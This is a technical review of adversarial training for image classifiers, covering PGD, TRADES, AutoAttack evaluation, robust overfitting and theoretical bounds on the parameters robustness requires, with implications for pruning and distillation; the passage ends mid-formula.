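# The capacity cost of adversarial training, and pruning and distillation as ways to shrink robust models

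## Adversarial training, model size and compression in brief

Adversarial training is a method of training neural networks, most often image classifiers, to produce correct outputs even when an attacker has slightly altered the input to cause a mistake. Researchers call this resistance adversarial robustness. Adversarial training takes several times as long as ordinary training and lowers accuracy on ordinary images. The best results come from very large networks, which phones, embedded boards and microcontrollers run slowly or cannot hold at all. Engineers can try to shrink these networks by pruning, which removes weights from a trained network, or by distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a large one. Both methods were developed for ordinary networks, where compression only had to preserve accuracy, but compressing a robust network must also preserve its resistance to attack.

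### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a network misclassifies it. The best-known one comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy. They took a photograph that the image classifier GoogLeNet correctly labelled "panda" and shifted its pixel values up or down by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. A person sees no difference, but GoogLeNet labelled the altered photograph "gibbon". The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints the picture with both labels.

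The attack computes the gradient of the network's loss (a measure of how wrong an answer is) with respect to every pixel, then shifts each pixel in the direction that raises the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues named this one-step procedure the fast gradient sign method and attributed its success to many small changes adding up. If an image has n pixel values and the weights acting on them have average size m, shifts of size ε that match the signs of the weights change the output by ε·m·n. Each shift is invisible, but n is in the thousands, so the total change can be large. Random noise of the same size does little because its contributions mostly cancel.

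The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to an image. Some limit is needed because an attacker who could change every pixel value by half its range could turn any picture plain grey. The usual choice is an ℓ∞ limit, which caps the change to each pixel value separately, while an ℓ2 limit caps the overall length of the change. Most of the experiments on compression use CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Each image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values on a scale from 0 to 255, and the attacker may change each one by up to 8. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs and 1,000 classes, the usual budget is 4/255.

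### Training against the worst case

Goodfellow and colleagues also trained a network on images attacked with their own method. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, its error rate on attacked images was 17.9%, against 89.4% without such training, and they had widened the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer along the way. A one-step attack turned out to be a weak sparring partner, though. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, found that at large budgets a network trained against it overfits to its narrow set of alterations and shows no robustness to an attack that takes several steps. They proposed a general objective, which has since become the standard one. Training should find the weights θ that solve

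min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where x is an image, y its correct label, δ the alteration, L the loss and E the average over the data. The maximum on the inside is the attack: with the weights held fixed, it picks the alteration within the budget that does the most damage. The minimum on the outside is the training, which adjusts the weights to make that worst damage as small as possible.

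Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so training approximates it with projected gradient descent, or PGD. The attack repeats a small version of the gradient-sign step and, after each one, pulls the image back inside the budget:

x′ ← Π( x′ + α · sign(∇L) )

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the current altered image x′, α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which for the ℓ∞ norm clips each pixel to within ε of its original value. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with ε = 8.

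In each training step, the program draws a batch of images, often 128, and adds a random alteration within the budget to each. It then runs the network forward, computes the gradient at every pixel, moves every pixel by 2 in the direction that raises the loss, and clips any change that exceeds the budget. It does this seven times. A pixel with an original value of 120, for example, can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. If the random start puts it at 123 and the gradient keeps pointing upward, it moves to 125, 127 and then 129, which is clipped to 128, where it stays unless the gradient changes sign. After the seventh round, the program updates the weights by ordinary gradient descent on the attacked images with their true labels. Each training step therefore takes eight forward and backward passes, compared with one in ordinary training.

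Adversarial training with PGD works only if the attack comes close to the true worst case and a weight update computed at the attacked images reduces the worst-case loss. The evidence for the first condition is experimental. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. Danskin's theorem supports the second condition, but it assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum, and real networks satisfy neither assumption. In practice, the worst-case loss still fell steadily during training.

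A popular variant changes the loss. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the errors a network makes under attack into two parts: images it gets wrong even without an attack, and images it gets right but which lie so close to a decision boundary that an attacker can push them across. Their method, TRADES, has one term for each:

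L( f(x), y ) + β · max over x′ of L( f(x), f(x′) )

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second measures how much the network's output f(x′) on the attacked image differs from its output f(x) on the clean one, without using the true label. In practice, this difference is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, as *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) explains. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution, q, is from another, p. It is the sum of pᵢ·log(pᵢ/qᵢ) over all classes and equals zero when the two distributions are the same.

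Raising the weight β improves robustness but lowers clean accuracy. With β = 1, a large network on CIFAR-10 classified 88.64% of clean images correctly and 49.14% of images under a 20-step PGD attack; with β = 6 the figures were 84.92% and 56.61%. Zhang and colleagues also constructed an example that shows why this trade-off exists, in which a line is divided into stripes of width ε whose classes alternate. A classifier that follows the stripes perfectly makes no errors on clean points, but an attacker who can move each point by up to ε can fool it on every one. A classifier that gives the same answer everywhere is wrong half the time, with or without an attack.

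### Measuring robustness

Papers on robust networks report clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly, and robust accuracy, the share it still classifies correctly under a specified attack and budget. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected both for the 98 CIFAR-10 models with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on RobustBench, a public leaderboard. Mean clean accuracy was 87.49% and mean robust accuracy was 53.44%. The most robust model reached 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy. On average, the robust models' clean accuracy was 7.59 points lower than that of the same or a closely related architecture with ordinary training.

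Measured robust accuracy is an upper limit, because a better attack might succeed where the tested one failed. For some years PGD was the usual test, and many defences looked much better under it than they were. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced the problem to PGD's fixed step size, its loss function, and the habit of relying on a single kind of attack. The loss function can fail because multiplying all of a network's output scores by a large constant leaves its decisions unchanged but raises its confidence in the winning class to almost exactly 1. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is then practically zero, so PGD has no direction to follow, and the network looks robust even if other attacks would succeed.

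AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step size, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other a loss that stays the same when the model's outputs are rescaled. FAB looks for the smallest change to an image that alters the model's prediction, and Square Attack is a random search that uses no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original paper reported for all but one of 49 published models, and more than ten points lower for 13 of them. One defence had 89.48% accuracy under PGD with the cross-entropy loss and 0% under the other PGD version.

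Networks with standard adversarial training lost much less. The model of Mądry and colleagues fell from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%, and TRADES fell from 56.43% to 53.08%. Three points is still more than the improvement many papers claim, so comparing one network's PGD figure with another's AutoAttack figure is not very informative. Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimum test, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still describes it as the benchmark most widely considered reliable.

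Robust accuracy also depends on when training stops. Longer training rarely hurts in ordinary deep learning, but Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that it hurts a great deal in adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the error on attacked test images fell to 43.2% just after the first cut in the learning rate, then climbed to 51.4% by the end of training, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling. This pattern, called robust overfitting, also appeared on ImageNet, where the error rose from 62.7% to 85.5%. Changing the size of the network did not eliminate it.

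The simplest remedy, early stopping, worked best. It keeps the weights from the point in training where the model performed best. With it, plain PGD training matched the 43.4% error that TRADES had reported as an advance. Some of these figures are slightly optimistic because Rice and colleagues chose the stopping point using the test set, when they should have used a separate validation set. Early stopping matters for compression because a pruned or distilled network can easily appear to beat its large original when the original was trained for too long.

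### Capacity and the networks that recur

The capacity of a network is the range of functions it can represent. No one can measure this directly for a deep network, so researchers count its parameters, the weights that training adjusts. They also count the multiply-accumulate operations needed to classify one image. A convolutional layer can have few weights but need many operations, because it reuses the same weights at every position in the image. For example, a layer with 3 × 3 filters, 64 input channels and 64 output channels has 3 × 3 × 64 × 64 = 36,864 weights. Applying them at each of the 1,024 positions of a CIFAR-10 image takes about 37.7 million multiply-accumulates.

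The table gives CIFAR-10 parameter counts for a few architectures that come up repeatedly. The first four counts are from *When NAS Meets Robustness* (2019), and the last two are from *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2022).

| Network | Design | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | Compact network for phones | 2.30 million |
| ResNet-18 | 18 layers, with shortcuts that carry a block's input past it | 11.17 million |
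| VGG-16 | Plain stack of 16 layers, no shortcuts | 14.73 million |
| WideResNet-28-10 | ResNet with 28 layers, ten times the base width | 36.48 million |
| WideResNet-34-10 | The same width with 34 layers | 46.2 million |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 70 layers, sixteen times the base width | 267 million |

MobileNetV2 saves weights by splitting the convolution into 3 × 3 filters that each process one channel and 1 × 1 filters that mix the channels. For a block with h × w image positions, d′ input channels, d″ output channels, k × k filters and an internal widening factor t, *MobileNetV2* (2018) gives the number of multiply-adds as h·w·d′·t·(d′ + k² + d″). The filter area k² is added to the channel counts, whereas an ordinary convolution would multiply by it.

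Huang and colleagues list 5.20 billion operations per image for WideResNet-28-10 and 38.8 billion for WideResNet-70-16. Papers differ on whether a multiplication and the addition after it count as one operation or two, so their figures may not be comparable. *Discovering Robust Convolutional Architecture at Targeted Capacity* (2020) lists 1.1 billion operations for ResNet-18 on images the size of CIFAR-10's, but adding up the layers gives about 0.56 billion multiply-accumulates. If each multiply-accumulate counts as one operation, WideResNet-70-16 uses roughly 70 times as many operations as ResNet-18 and has 24 times as many parameters.

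### Pruning and distillation

Pruning dates from the late 1980s. Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Pruning*, state it as a search for a mask m, a list with a 1 for every weight to keep and a 0 for every weight to remove:

min over m of Σ L( θ ⊙ m, x, y ), with at most k ones in m

The symbol ⊙ multiplies each weight by its entry in the mask, and the sum runs over the training images. The number k follows from the sparsity, the share of weights to remove. With p weights and sparsity s, k = p·(1 − s), so ResNet-18 at 90% sparsity keeps about 1.1 million of its 11.17 million. (The entries can also stand for whole filters or channels, which makes a difference on real hardware.)

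Gradient descent cannot find the best mask directly, because each mask entry is either 0 or 1, with no values in between. Trying every mask is also impractical, since there are about 17 trillion ways to keep 10 weights out of 100. The simplest shortcut is magnitude pruning, which removes the weights with the smallest absolute values. Other methods give each weight a continuous score, train the scores by gradient descent, and keep the weights that score highest. The classical routine trains the full network, prunes it, and then fine-tunes the remaining weights to recover lost accuracy. To prune for robustness, most methods use adversarial training for both the initial training and the fine-tuning. Piras and colleagues counted 26 methods that aim to make networks both sparse and robust.

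Distillation trains a separate small network, the student, and leaves the large network, the teacher, unchanged. The student learns from the correct labels and from the teacher's probabilities over all classes, called soft labels. Soft labels carry information about how the classes relate that the correct label alone lacks. For example, the teacher might rate a picture of a cat as slightly dog-like and not at all truck-like, which indicates that cats resemble dogs more than trucks.

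A well-trained teacher is usually so sure of its answer that the other probabilities nearly vanish. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, dealt with this by dividing the teacher's output scores z by a temperature T before turning them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T)

With scores of 8, 4 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of about 0.98, 0.02 and 0.0003. A temperature of 4 gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the ranking of the wrong answers becomes visible. The student uses the same temperature during training, and its loss combines both sources:

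(1 − α) · CE( y, q ) + α · T² · KL( p at T ‖ q at T )

CE is the cross-entropy loss with the correct label y, computed at temperature 1, and α sets the balance between the two terms. The teacher's and student's probabilities are p and q. The factor T² compensates for the soft-label term's gradients, which shrink roughly as 1/T² when the temperature rises. Hinton and colleagues wrote the second term as a cross-entropy, which differs from the KL divergence only by a constant that does not depend on the student.

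In the MNIST experiment in "Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network", the teacher made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller student network made 146 with ordinary training and 74 with distillation. A student trained without any images of the digit 3 still recognised 98.6% of the threes in the test set after one correction to its output. The best temperature depended on the student's size. With 300 or more units per layer, all temperatures above 8 worked about equally well, but with 30 units the best range was 2.5 to 4.

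The ordinary distillation loss and the basic pruning problem involve only clean images, so both methods have to be changed to account for robustness. Even then, the resulting networks may be too small to be robust. Mądry and colleagues concluded that withstanding strong attacks takes much more capacity than classifying clean images, and they saw small networks collapse under adversarial training into giving the same answer for every input.

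## Why a robust classifier can need more parameters

An ordinary classifier has to place each training image on the correct side of its decision boundary. A robust classifier has to do the same for every allowed alteration of the image. Under an ℓ∞ budget, these alterations fill a box centred on the image, so the boundary has to run between boxes instead of points and may need more bends. Mądry and colleagues drew this picture to explain why robust networks need more capacity.

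Even with only three points in a plane, a robust classifier can need more parameters than a standard one. Suppose one class has points at (0, 1) and (4, 1) and the other has a point at (2, 0). The horizontal line at height 0.5 separates them. Now suppose an attacker can change each coordinate by up to 0.7, so each point can move anywhere within a square box. The three boxes do not overlap, yet no straight line separates the classes. The two upper boxes contain (0, 0.3) and (4, 0.3), so any line with both boxes on one side also has the midpoint, (2, 0.3), on that side. But this midpoint is in the lower box, which reaches up to height 0.7.

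A boundary with one bend works, for example height = 1.3 − 0.8·|x − 2|. The straight line needs no hidden units, but computing |x − 2| takes two ReLUs, which are hidden units that pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise. Whether these extra units are needed depends on the budget. Below 0.5, the straight line is still good enough, and at 1, the boxes touch and no classifier can be robust.

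### More data, more computation or more capacity

The boxes illustrate a shortage of capacity, but robust training can also fail because there are too few examples, or because no practical algorithm can find a robust network. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, treats capacity, data and computation as separate hypotheses. The capacity hypothesis is about the classification task itself, while the other two are about learning it. Nakkiran sets aside the possibility that no robust classifier exists, because people seem to recognise images robustly.

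A network with too little capacity misclassifies attacked images even in its training set, while one with too little data classifies those correctly but fails on attacked test images. A computational obstacle is harder to recognise because training also stalls on the training set, as it would for lack of capacity. A small network's failure under adversarial training therefore does not by itself establish that no robust network of that size exists. Such an obstacle is at least possible in theory because, as Nakkiran notes, there is a task on which no polynomial-time algorithm can learn a robust classifier, under standard cryptographic assumptions.

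*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) analyses a model in which each example x is y·θ plus Gaussian noise, where the class y is +1 or −1 and θ is a fixed vector whose d coordinates have a typical size of 1. If the noise in each coordinate is no larger than about d^(1/4), one example is enough to build a classifier with at most 1% error on clean data, using y·x as the weights.

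A rough calculation shows how many more examples robustness requires. The classifier's score on a clean input is about d, and an attacker can lower it by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If the weights are built from one example, each weight is mostly noise of size d^(1/4), so the attacker can lower the score by about ε·d^(5/4). This exceeds d once ε passes roughly d^(−1/4). Averaging over n examples shrinks the noise by a factor of √n, so the classifier becomes robust when n is above roughly ε²·√d.

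Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning algorithm can do much better. With fewer than about ε²·√d / log d examples, the expected robust error is close to one half, the error rate of random guessing. For an input the size of a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55. The bound holds for every kind of classifier, so adding parameters cannot help under this data model.

In one CIFAR-10 experiment, a wide residual network fitted the attacked training images completely but classified only 47% of attacked test images correctly, compared with about 87% of clean ones. The gap between training and test accuracy on attacked images is a symptom of too little training data. On MNIST, this gap was small.

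Data and capacity can also substitute for each other. In a second model from Schmidt and colleagues, every coordinate is +1 or −1 and matches its class's pattern slightly more often than not. Linear classifiers again need many more examples for robustness than for clean accuracy, but a classifier that first replaces each input value with its sign needs no more examples than ordinary learning does. MNIST pixels are mostly black or white, and adding a similar thresholding layer reduced the number of MNIST examples that robust training needed.

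### Two tasks on which simple classifiers fail

Nakkiran's first construction uses the same kind of binary data but considers only which classifiers exist, not how they are learned. The class y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each of n coordinates equals y with probability 0.51 and −y with probability 0.49. The "simple" classifiers are the linear ones, which output the sign of a weighted sum of the coordinates.

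Suppose n = 10,000 and the classifier adds up the coordinates with equal weights. For class +1, each coordinate has mean 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02 and a standard deviation close to 1, so the sum has mean 200 and standard deviation about 100. (The paper gives the coordinate mean as 0.01, but its probabilities give 0.02.) The sum has the wrong sign only when it falls more than two standard deviations below its mean, which happens about 2.3% of the time. Moving every coordinate by a random amount between −1/2 and 1/2 raises the standard deviation only to about 104 and the error to about 2.7%. An attacker with a budget of ε = 1/2 moves every coordinate in the same direction, which shifts the sum by 5,000, or 25 times its mean, and raises the error to practically 100%.

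Choosing other weights does not make the linear classifier robust. With equal weights on k coordinates, it withstands the attack only if more than three quarters of those coordinates agree with the class. A classifier that reads a single coordinate is right 51% of the time, with or without an attack. With three coordinates, clean accuracy rises to 51.5%, but robust accuracy falls to 13.3% because all three now have to agree. With all 10,000, clean accuracy is 97.7% and robust accuracy is practically zero. Nakkiran proved that the robust error stays above a constant for any choice of weights, and the steps of the proof give a constant of about 11% for this budget.

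A classifier can withstand this attack by rounding each coordinate to +1 or −1 before adding. An attacked +1 is still at least 1/2 and an attacked −1 is at most −1/2, so rounding recovers the original data exactly and the error stays at 2.3%. A ReLU network can do the rounding with two hidden units per coordinate, since ReLU(2x + 1) − ReLU(2x − 1) − 1 equals the original value for every x the attacker can produce.

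Unlike in the striped example of Zhang and colleagues, where no classifier could be both accurate and robust, a somewhat larger classifier can be both in this example. The trade-off exists here only among linear classifiers. So when small networks lose clean accuracy as they gain robustness, the cause may be their limited capacity rather than the data.

Robustness can require more computation than rounding, as Nakkiran's second construction shows. The construction uses a string z of n random bits and a function g that assigns 0 or 1 to each string. The input is the number ε·g(z) followed by z, and the correct class is g(z). An ordinary classifier can read the class from the first coordinate without error. But an attacker can shift that coordinate by ε, making it the same for both classes. A robust classifier therefore has to recover z from the remaining coordinates, by rounding if ε is small,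 and then compute g(z).

If g is a random function, no method of computing it is much shorter than a complete table, which has 2ⁿ entries, about a million for n = 20 and about 10³⁰ for n = 100. Nakkiran proved that every classifier whose running time is below a certain exponential in n has a robust error of nearly one half, although a perfectly robust classifier exists. In the full construction, each coordinate on its own is uniformly random between 0 and 1. The shortcut is to read the answer from small differences between pairs of coordinates, which an attacker can cancel, while the bits of z lie in differences of one half, which are too large to cancel.

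Nakkiran concedes that such a function is unlikely to occur in nature, and suggests instead a function that is merely too hard for the networks in use. Photographs may well contain features that are easy to compute and easy to destroy, but we can't use the construction to estimate how many parameters a network needs to classify images without them.

### Memorising data with a safety margin

Bounds on the number of parameters exist for a simpler problem, in which a network only has to fit its training data. Robust memorisation means that the network gives the correct label at every training point and everywhere within a fixed radius of it. Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, measured the difficulty by a ratio:

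ρ = radius ÷ half the smallest distance between two training points with different labels

At ρ = 0 this is ordinary memorisation. At ρ = 1 the balls around two differently labelled points touch, and no continuous function can give each ball its own label. Only the ratio ρ matters, because rescaling the whole data set changes the values of the first layer's weights but not how many there are.

For N points in d dimensions, with distances in the ℓ2 norm, Kim and colleagues proved that a network able to robustly memorise any such data set needs a number of parameters of at least the order of

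(ρ²·min{N, d} + 1)·d + min{ 1/√(1−ρ²), √d }·√N

The term before the √N term comes from the width of the first layer, which must be at least ρ²·min{N−1, d}. With N = 10,000 and d = 100, the layer needs at least 25 units at ρ = 0.5 and 81 at ρ = 0.9. Each unit has 100 incoming weights, so the layer needs at least 2,500 and 8,100 weights, respectively.

The proof for N = d + 1 places one point at the origin, with its own label, and the other d points at distance 1 along the d axes. Half the smallest distance between points is 1/2, so the radius is ρ/2. A first layer with m units multiplies the input by an m × d matrix, and moving the input along a direction that this matrix sends to zero (its null space) does not change the network's output. An attacker may move both the origin and an axis point by ρ/2, so each axis point must lie at least ρ from the null space for the network to tell the two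 apart. But the squared distances of the d axis points from the null space add up to at most m, so at least one of them is no more than m/d. This gives ρ² ≤ m/d, or m ≥ ρ²·d.

Kim and colleagues also constructed networks that are large enough for every data set of a given size. The table leaves out constant and logarithmic factors.

| Range of ρ | Range for N = 10,000 and d = 100 | Sufficient parameters, counting zeros | Sufficient nonzero weights |
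|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1/(5N√d) | Up to 0.000002 | √N + d | √N + d |
| 1/(5N√d) to 1/(5√d) | 0.000002 to 0.02 | N·d^(1/4)·ρ^(1/2) + d | N·d^(1/4)·ρ^(1/2) + d |
| 1/(5√d) to 1 | 0.02 to 1 | N·d²·ρ⁴ + d | N·d·ρ² + d |

For ratios ρ up to 1/(5N√d), robust memorisation needs no more parameters than ordinary memorisation, about √N. The network projects the data onto a few dimensions, lays a grid over them and looks up the label of each grid cell. If every ball fits inside one cell, the lookup is correct on the whole ball. For larger ratios, up to 1/(5√d), some balls cross the edges of cells, so the network handles the points in groups and makes errors on an arbitrarily small share of each ball. Above 1/(5√d), projecting onto so few dimensions would make the balls overlap, so the network has to keep a number of dimensions proportional to ρ²·d, which makes its layers wider. In this range, doubling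 ρ multiplies the sufficient parameter count by 16.

The range in which robustness provably requires no extra parameters is too narrow to matter for images. For a data set of CIFAR-10's size, with N = 50,000 and d = 3,072, it ends at a ratio of about 7 × 10⁻⁸. Changing a single pixel value by the smallest 8-bit step gives a ratio of at least 10⁻⁴, since no two such images can be more than about 55 apart when pixel values run from 0 to 1. Above that range, the lower and upper bounds are far apart, and the number of parameters needed is unknown.

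The bounds change if only nonzero weights are counted. The lower bound loses its width term, because a wide layer may consist mostly of zeros, and only min{ 1/√(1−ρ²), √d }·√N remains. For ratios above 1/(5√d), the sufficient number of weights falls by a factor of ρ²·d, which is 25 in the example at ρ = 0.5. Robust memorisation thus needs wide layers, but many of their weights can be zero. This matters for pruning, because removing individual weights preserves a layer's width, whereas removing whole units reduces it. For ℓ∞ attacks with a ratio above one half, Kim and colleagues proved that the first layer needs at least min{N−1, d} units, which would be 3,072 for CIFAR-10. However, these lower bounds apply to fully connected layers and come from data sets built to be as difficult as possible, and real photographs may be much easier.

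### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a bound that holds for typical random data instead of the worst data set. They measured robustness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest value of |f(x) − f(x′)| / ‖x − x′‖ over all pairs of inputs. If the constant is small, a small change to the input can only change the output slightly. For example, if a two-class network outputs 0.8 for an image, changes its answer at 0 and has a Lipschitz constant of 2, an attacker has to move the image by at least 0.4 in the ℓ2 norm to change the answer.

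Suppose a model with p parameters fits n training examples in d dimensions, and its mean squared error is smaller than the noise level σ² of the labels by some margin η. Then, with high probability,

Lip(f) ≳ (η/σ) · √( n·d / p )

where ≳ leaves out constant and logarithmic factors. Fitting n labels takes about n parameters. By this bound, fitting them with a Lipschitz constant that does not grow with n or d takes about n·d. With the pixel count as the dimension, n·d for CIFAR-10 is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million. That lies between the sizes of WideResNet-34-10 and WideResNet-70-16.

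The result rests on several assumptions. The labels must contain some noise, so that σ² is above zero. The weights must be of reasonable size (at most polynomial in n and d), and the output must change smoothly when the weights do. The most demanding assumption is isoperimetry, which requires every function with Lipschitz constant L to stay close to its average on the data:

P( |f(x) − average| ≥ t ) ≤ 2·exp( −d·t² / (2·c·L²) )

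Here c is a constant that depends on the distribution. With c = 1, L = 1 and d = 3,072, a deviation of 0.1 or more has a probability below one in two million. High-dimensional Gaussian data and points spread evenly over a sphere satisfy the condition. The data may also be a mixture of several such distributions.

The proof first bounds the chance that a single function f, fixed before the labels are seen, fits random labels of +1 or −1. To fit the data, f has to be near +1 on about half of the examples and near −1 on the rest. If f is smooth, isoperimetry implies that for at least one of these two values, the probability that f is near it on a random example is at most about exp(−d/L²). The chance that f fits all n examples is then at most about exp(−n·d/L²).

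The logarithm of the number of functions that a model with p parameters can represent is about p, up to logarithmic factors. For example, if each weight had 100 distinguishable settings, there would be 100^p functions. The probability that any of them fits the data is at most the number of functions times the probability that a single one fits, or about exp(p − n·d/L²). This is vanishingly small unless L² is at least about n·d/p. The argument holds regardless of how training finds the function.

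The bound is also close to the best possible. Bubeck and Sellke described a function that places a smooth bump of the correct height on each training point. When the points are at least a distance of 1 apart, as random points on a high-dimensional sphere almost always are, the bumps do not overlap and the function is smooth. It needs n·(d + 1) parameters to store the coordinates and label of every point. A function with fewer parameters can first project the points onto p/n dimensions, but this brings them closer together, so the bumps have to be steeper and the Lipschitz constant rises to about √(n·d/p).

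Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with real data in a discussion they call highly speculative. They replaced d with a smaller effective dimension because images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. For MNIST, with 60,000 images and an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law gives one million to ten million parameters. In the MNIST experiment of Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy rose sharply near 200,000 parameters and was still improving near three million. These results match the law only loosely, but they fit it better than the classical rule of one parameter per equation, which Bubeck and Sellke put at about 10,000 parameters.

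Bubeck and Sellke estimated that a robust ImageNet model would need 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters, while the robustly trained networks of the time had 10⁸ to 10⁹. They raised the possibility that robust ImageNet models did not exist simply because networks were too small. The estimate depends heavily on its inputs. It assumes 14 million images, the size of the full ImageNet collection, but the usual 1,000-class benchmark has about 1.28 million. It also assumes an effective dimension in the thousands, although they cite a measurement of about 40. With 1.28 million images and 40 dimensions, the same formula gives about 51 million parameters. They warn that such measurements may not fit their setting, because data packed into a small region behave as if they had more dimensions. Still, the estimate can change by three orders of magnitude, so it is of little help in choosing a network.

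### What the law implies for pruning and distillation

Bubeck and Sellke also proved a version for sparse models. If at most s of the p weights are nonzero, then, with confidence 1 − δ,

Lip(f) ≥ (η / (σ·√(C·c))) · √( n·d / ( s·log( p·(1 + 60·W·J/η) ) + log(4/δ) ) )

where C is a universal constant, W bounds the range of the weights and J measures how strongly the output depends on them. In the dense version, p·log(1 + 60·W·J/η) takes the place of the term with s. The number of nonzero weights has therefore replaced the total number, and p survives only inside the logarithm.

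At 90% sparsity, s = p/10, and the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant rises by a factor of about √10 ≈ 3.2, up to logarithms. The extra p in the logarithm accounts for the choice of mask, since there are at most p^s ways to choose which s weights to keep. This has little effect in a deep network, because the factor J already contributes about log p for every layer. For a network with the depth and size of ResNet-18, the choice of mask adds about 5% to the logarithm, and the bound rises by a factor of about 3.1.

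With d set to CIFAR-10's input dimension and constants omitted, pruning 90% of the weights raises √(n·d/p) from about 3.7 to 11.7 for ResNet-18 and from about 0.8 to 2.4 for WideResNet-70-16. By this measure, the pruned WideResNet is still less constrained than the unpruned ResNet-18, because it keeps 26.7 million weights. However, these figures are only lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant. If a dense network's Lipschitz constant is far above its lower bound, pruning can raise the bound without making the network less smooth.

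Bubeck and Sellke argue that distillation cannot get around the law by passing a smooth function from a large teacher to a small student. Their bound holds at once for every function that the student can represent, and a teacher does not add to those functions. Even if one treats the student as a sparse member of the teacher's larger family, the bound depends only on the logarithm of the teacher's size, so the teacher would have to be exponentially large to make a real difference.

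Distillation may still improve robustness. The law limits the best trade-off that a student of a given size can reach, and ordinary adversarial training may fall well short of that limit. A student trained on soft labels may also never fit the noise in the original labels, in which case the law does not apply to it.

### How far the law reaches

The law of robustness applies only to models whose training error is below the noise level. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) cites a figure of 3.3% wrong labels for widely used data sets. If a two-class data set has this share of wrong labels, and its labels are +1 and −1, the noise level σ² is about 0.128. A model that predicts the average label for each kind of image has exactly this error, and it may be smooth and small. The law applies when the error is lower, because the model must then have fitted some of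 the wrong labels.

Bubeck and Sellke therefore point out that stopping training at the noise level would avoid the need for n·d parameters. They regard the early-stopping results of Rice and colleagues as confirmation. The results fit the idea, but Rice and colleagues measured test error, not the Lipschitz constant, and chose the stopping point without estimating the label noise. So their experiments support early stopping as a method more directly than they support the law as its explanation.

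The law's strength also comes largely from isoperimetry. Wu and colleagues dropped this assumption and proved a weaker bound for any data in a bounded region:

Lip(f) ≳ η · √( n/p )

Wu and colleagues' bound lacks the factor √d because, for general data, a smooth function need not stay so close to its average. A smooth fit might then be possible with about n parameters, which for CIFAR-10 is 50,000 instead of 154 million. They conclude that moderate overparametrisation may be enough, and point out that networks with about a million parameters can robustly fit CIFAR-10. Their bound also holds for the ℓ∞ norm, whereas Bubeck and Sellke only expected theirs to. Both bounds give only a necessary condition, so neither guarantees that a network of the stated size will be robust.

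They also proved that any function fitting noisy labels must have a steepness of at least order n^(1/d), where n is the number of examples and d is the dimension, no matter how many parameters it has. When there are many examples relative to the dimension, points with conflicting labels lie so close together that a function fitting them must be steep. With 50,000 examples, n^(1/d) is about 3 in 10 dimensions but only 1.004 in 3,072 dimensions, so the effect is negligible unless the effective dimension of images is very low.

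Several results extend the law to new settings. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) recovers the original √(n·d/p) bound for data with heavier tails than isoperimetry allows, but needs an extra condition on capacity. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) gives a version for classifiers, in which low training error and stable, confident predictions together again require about n·d parameters.

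The limit on the size of the weights also matters, because Bubeck and Sellke found three-layer networks with huge weights that violate the law. In *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, Shmalo (2026) proved that, up to one logarithmic factor, the law holds for two-layer ReLU networks with weights of any size. With m hidden units, the bound is about √(n/m). The proof uses the fact that each ReLU puts a crease in the function along a flat surface, and that creases on different surfaces cannot cancel out. A smooth function can therefore have only mild creases, however large the weights that produce them.

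Shmalo's bound also holds if we count distinct creases instead of hidden units, so several units that crease the function along the same surface count as one. In a two-layer network, the extra units therefore don't lower the bound, and a pruning method could merge them without raising it.

None of these bounds concerns robust accuracy on new images, which is what experiments measure. Bubeck and Sellke called the relation between the two an open problem, and More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, have worked out part of it. If a model with Lipschitz constant L beats the noise level by a margin η on its training data, and an attacker can move each input by r, then the mean squared error under attack is higher on new data than on the training data by at least

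η − 2·L·r·√(σ² − η) − L²·r²

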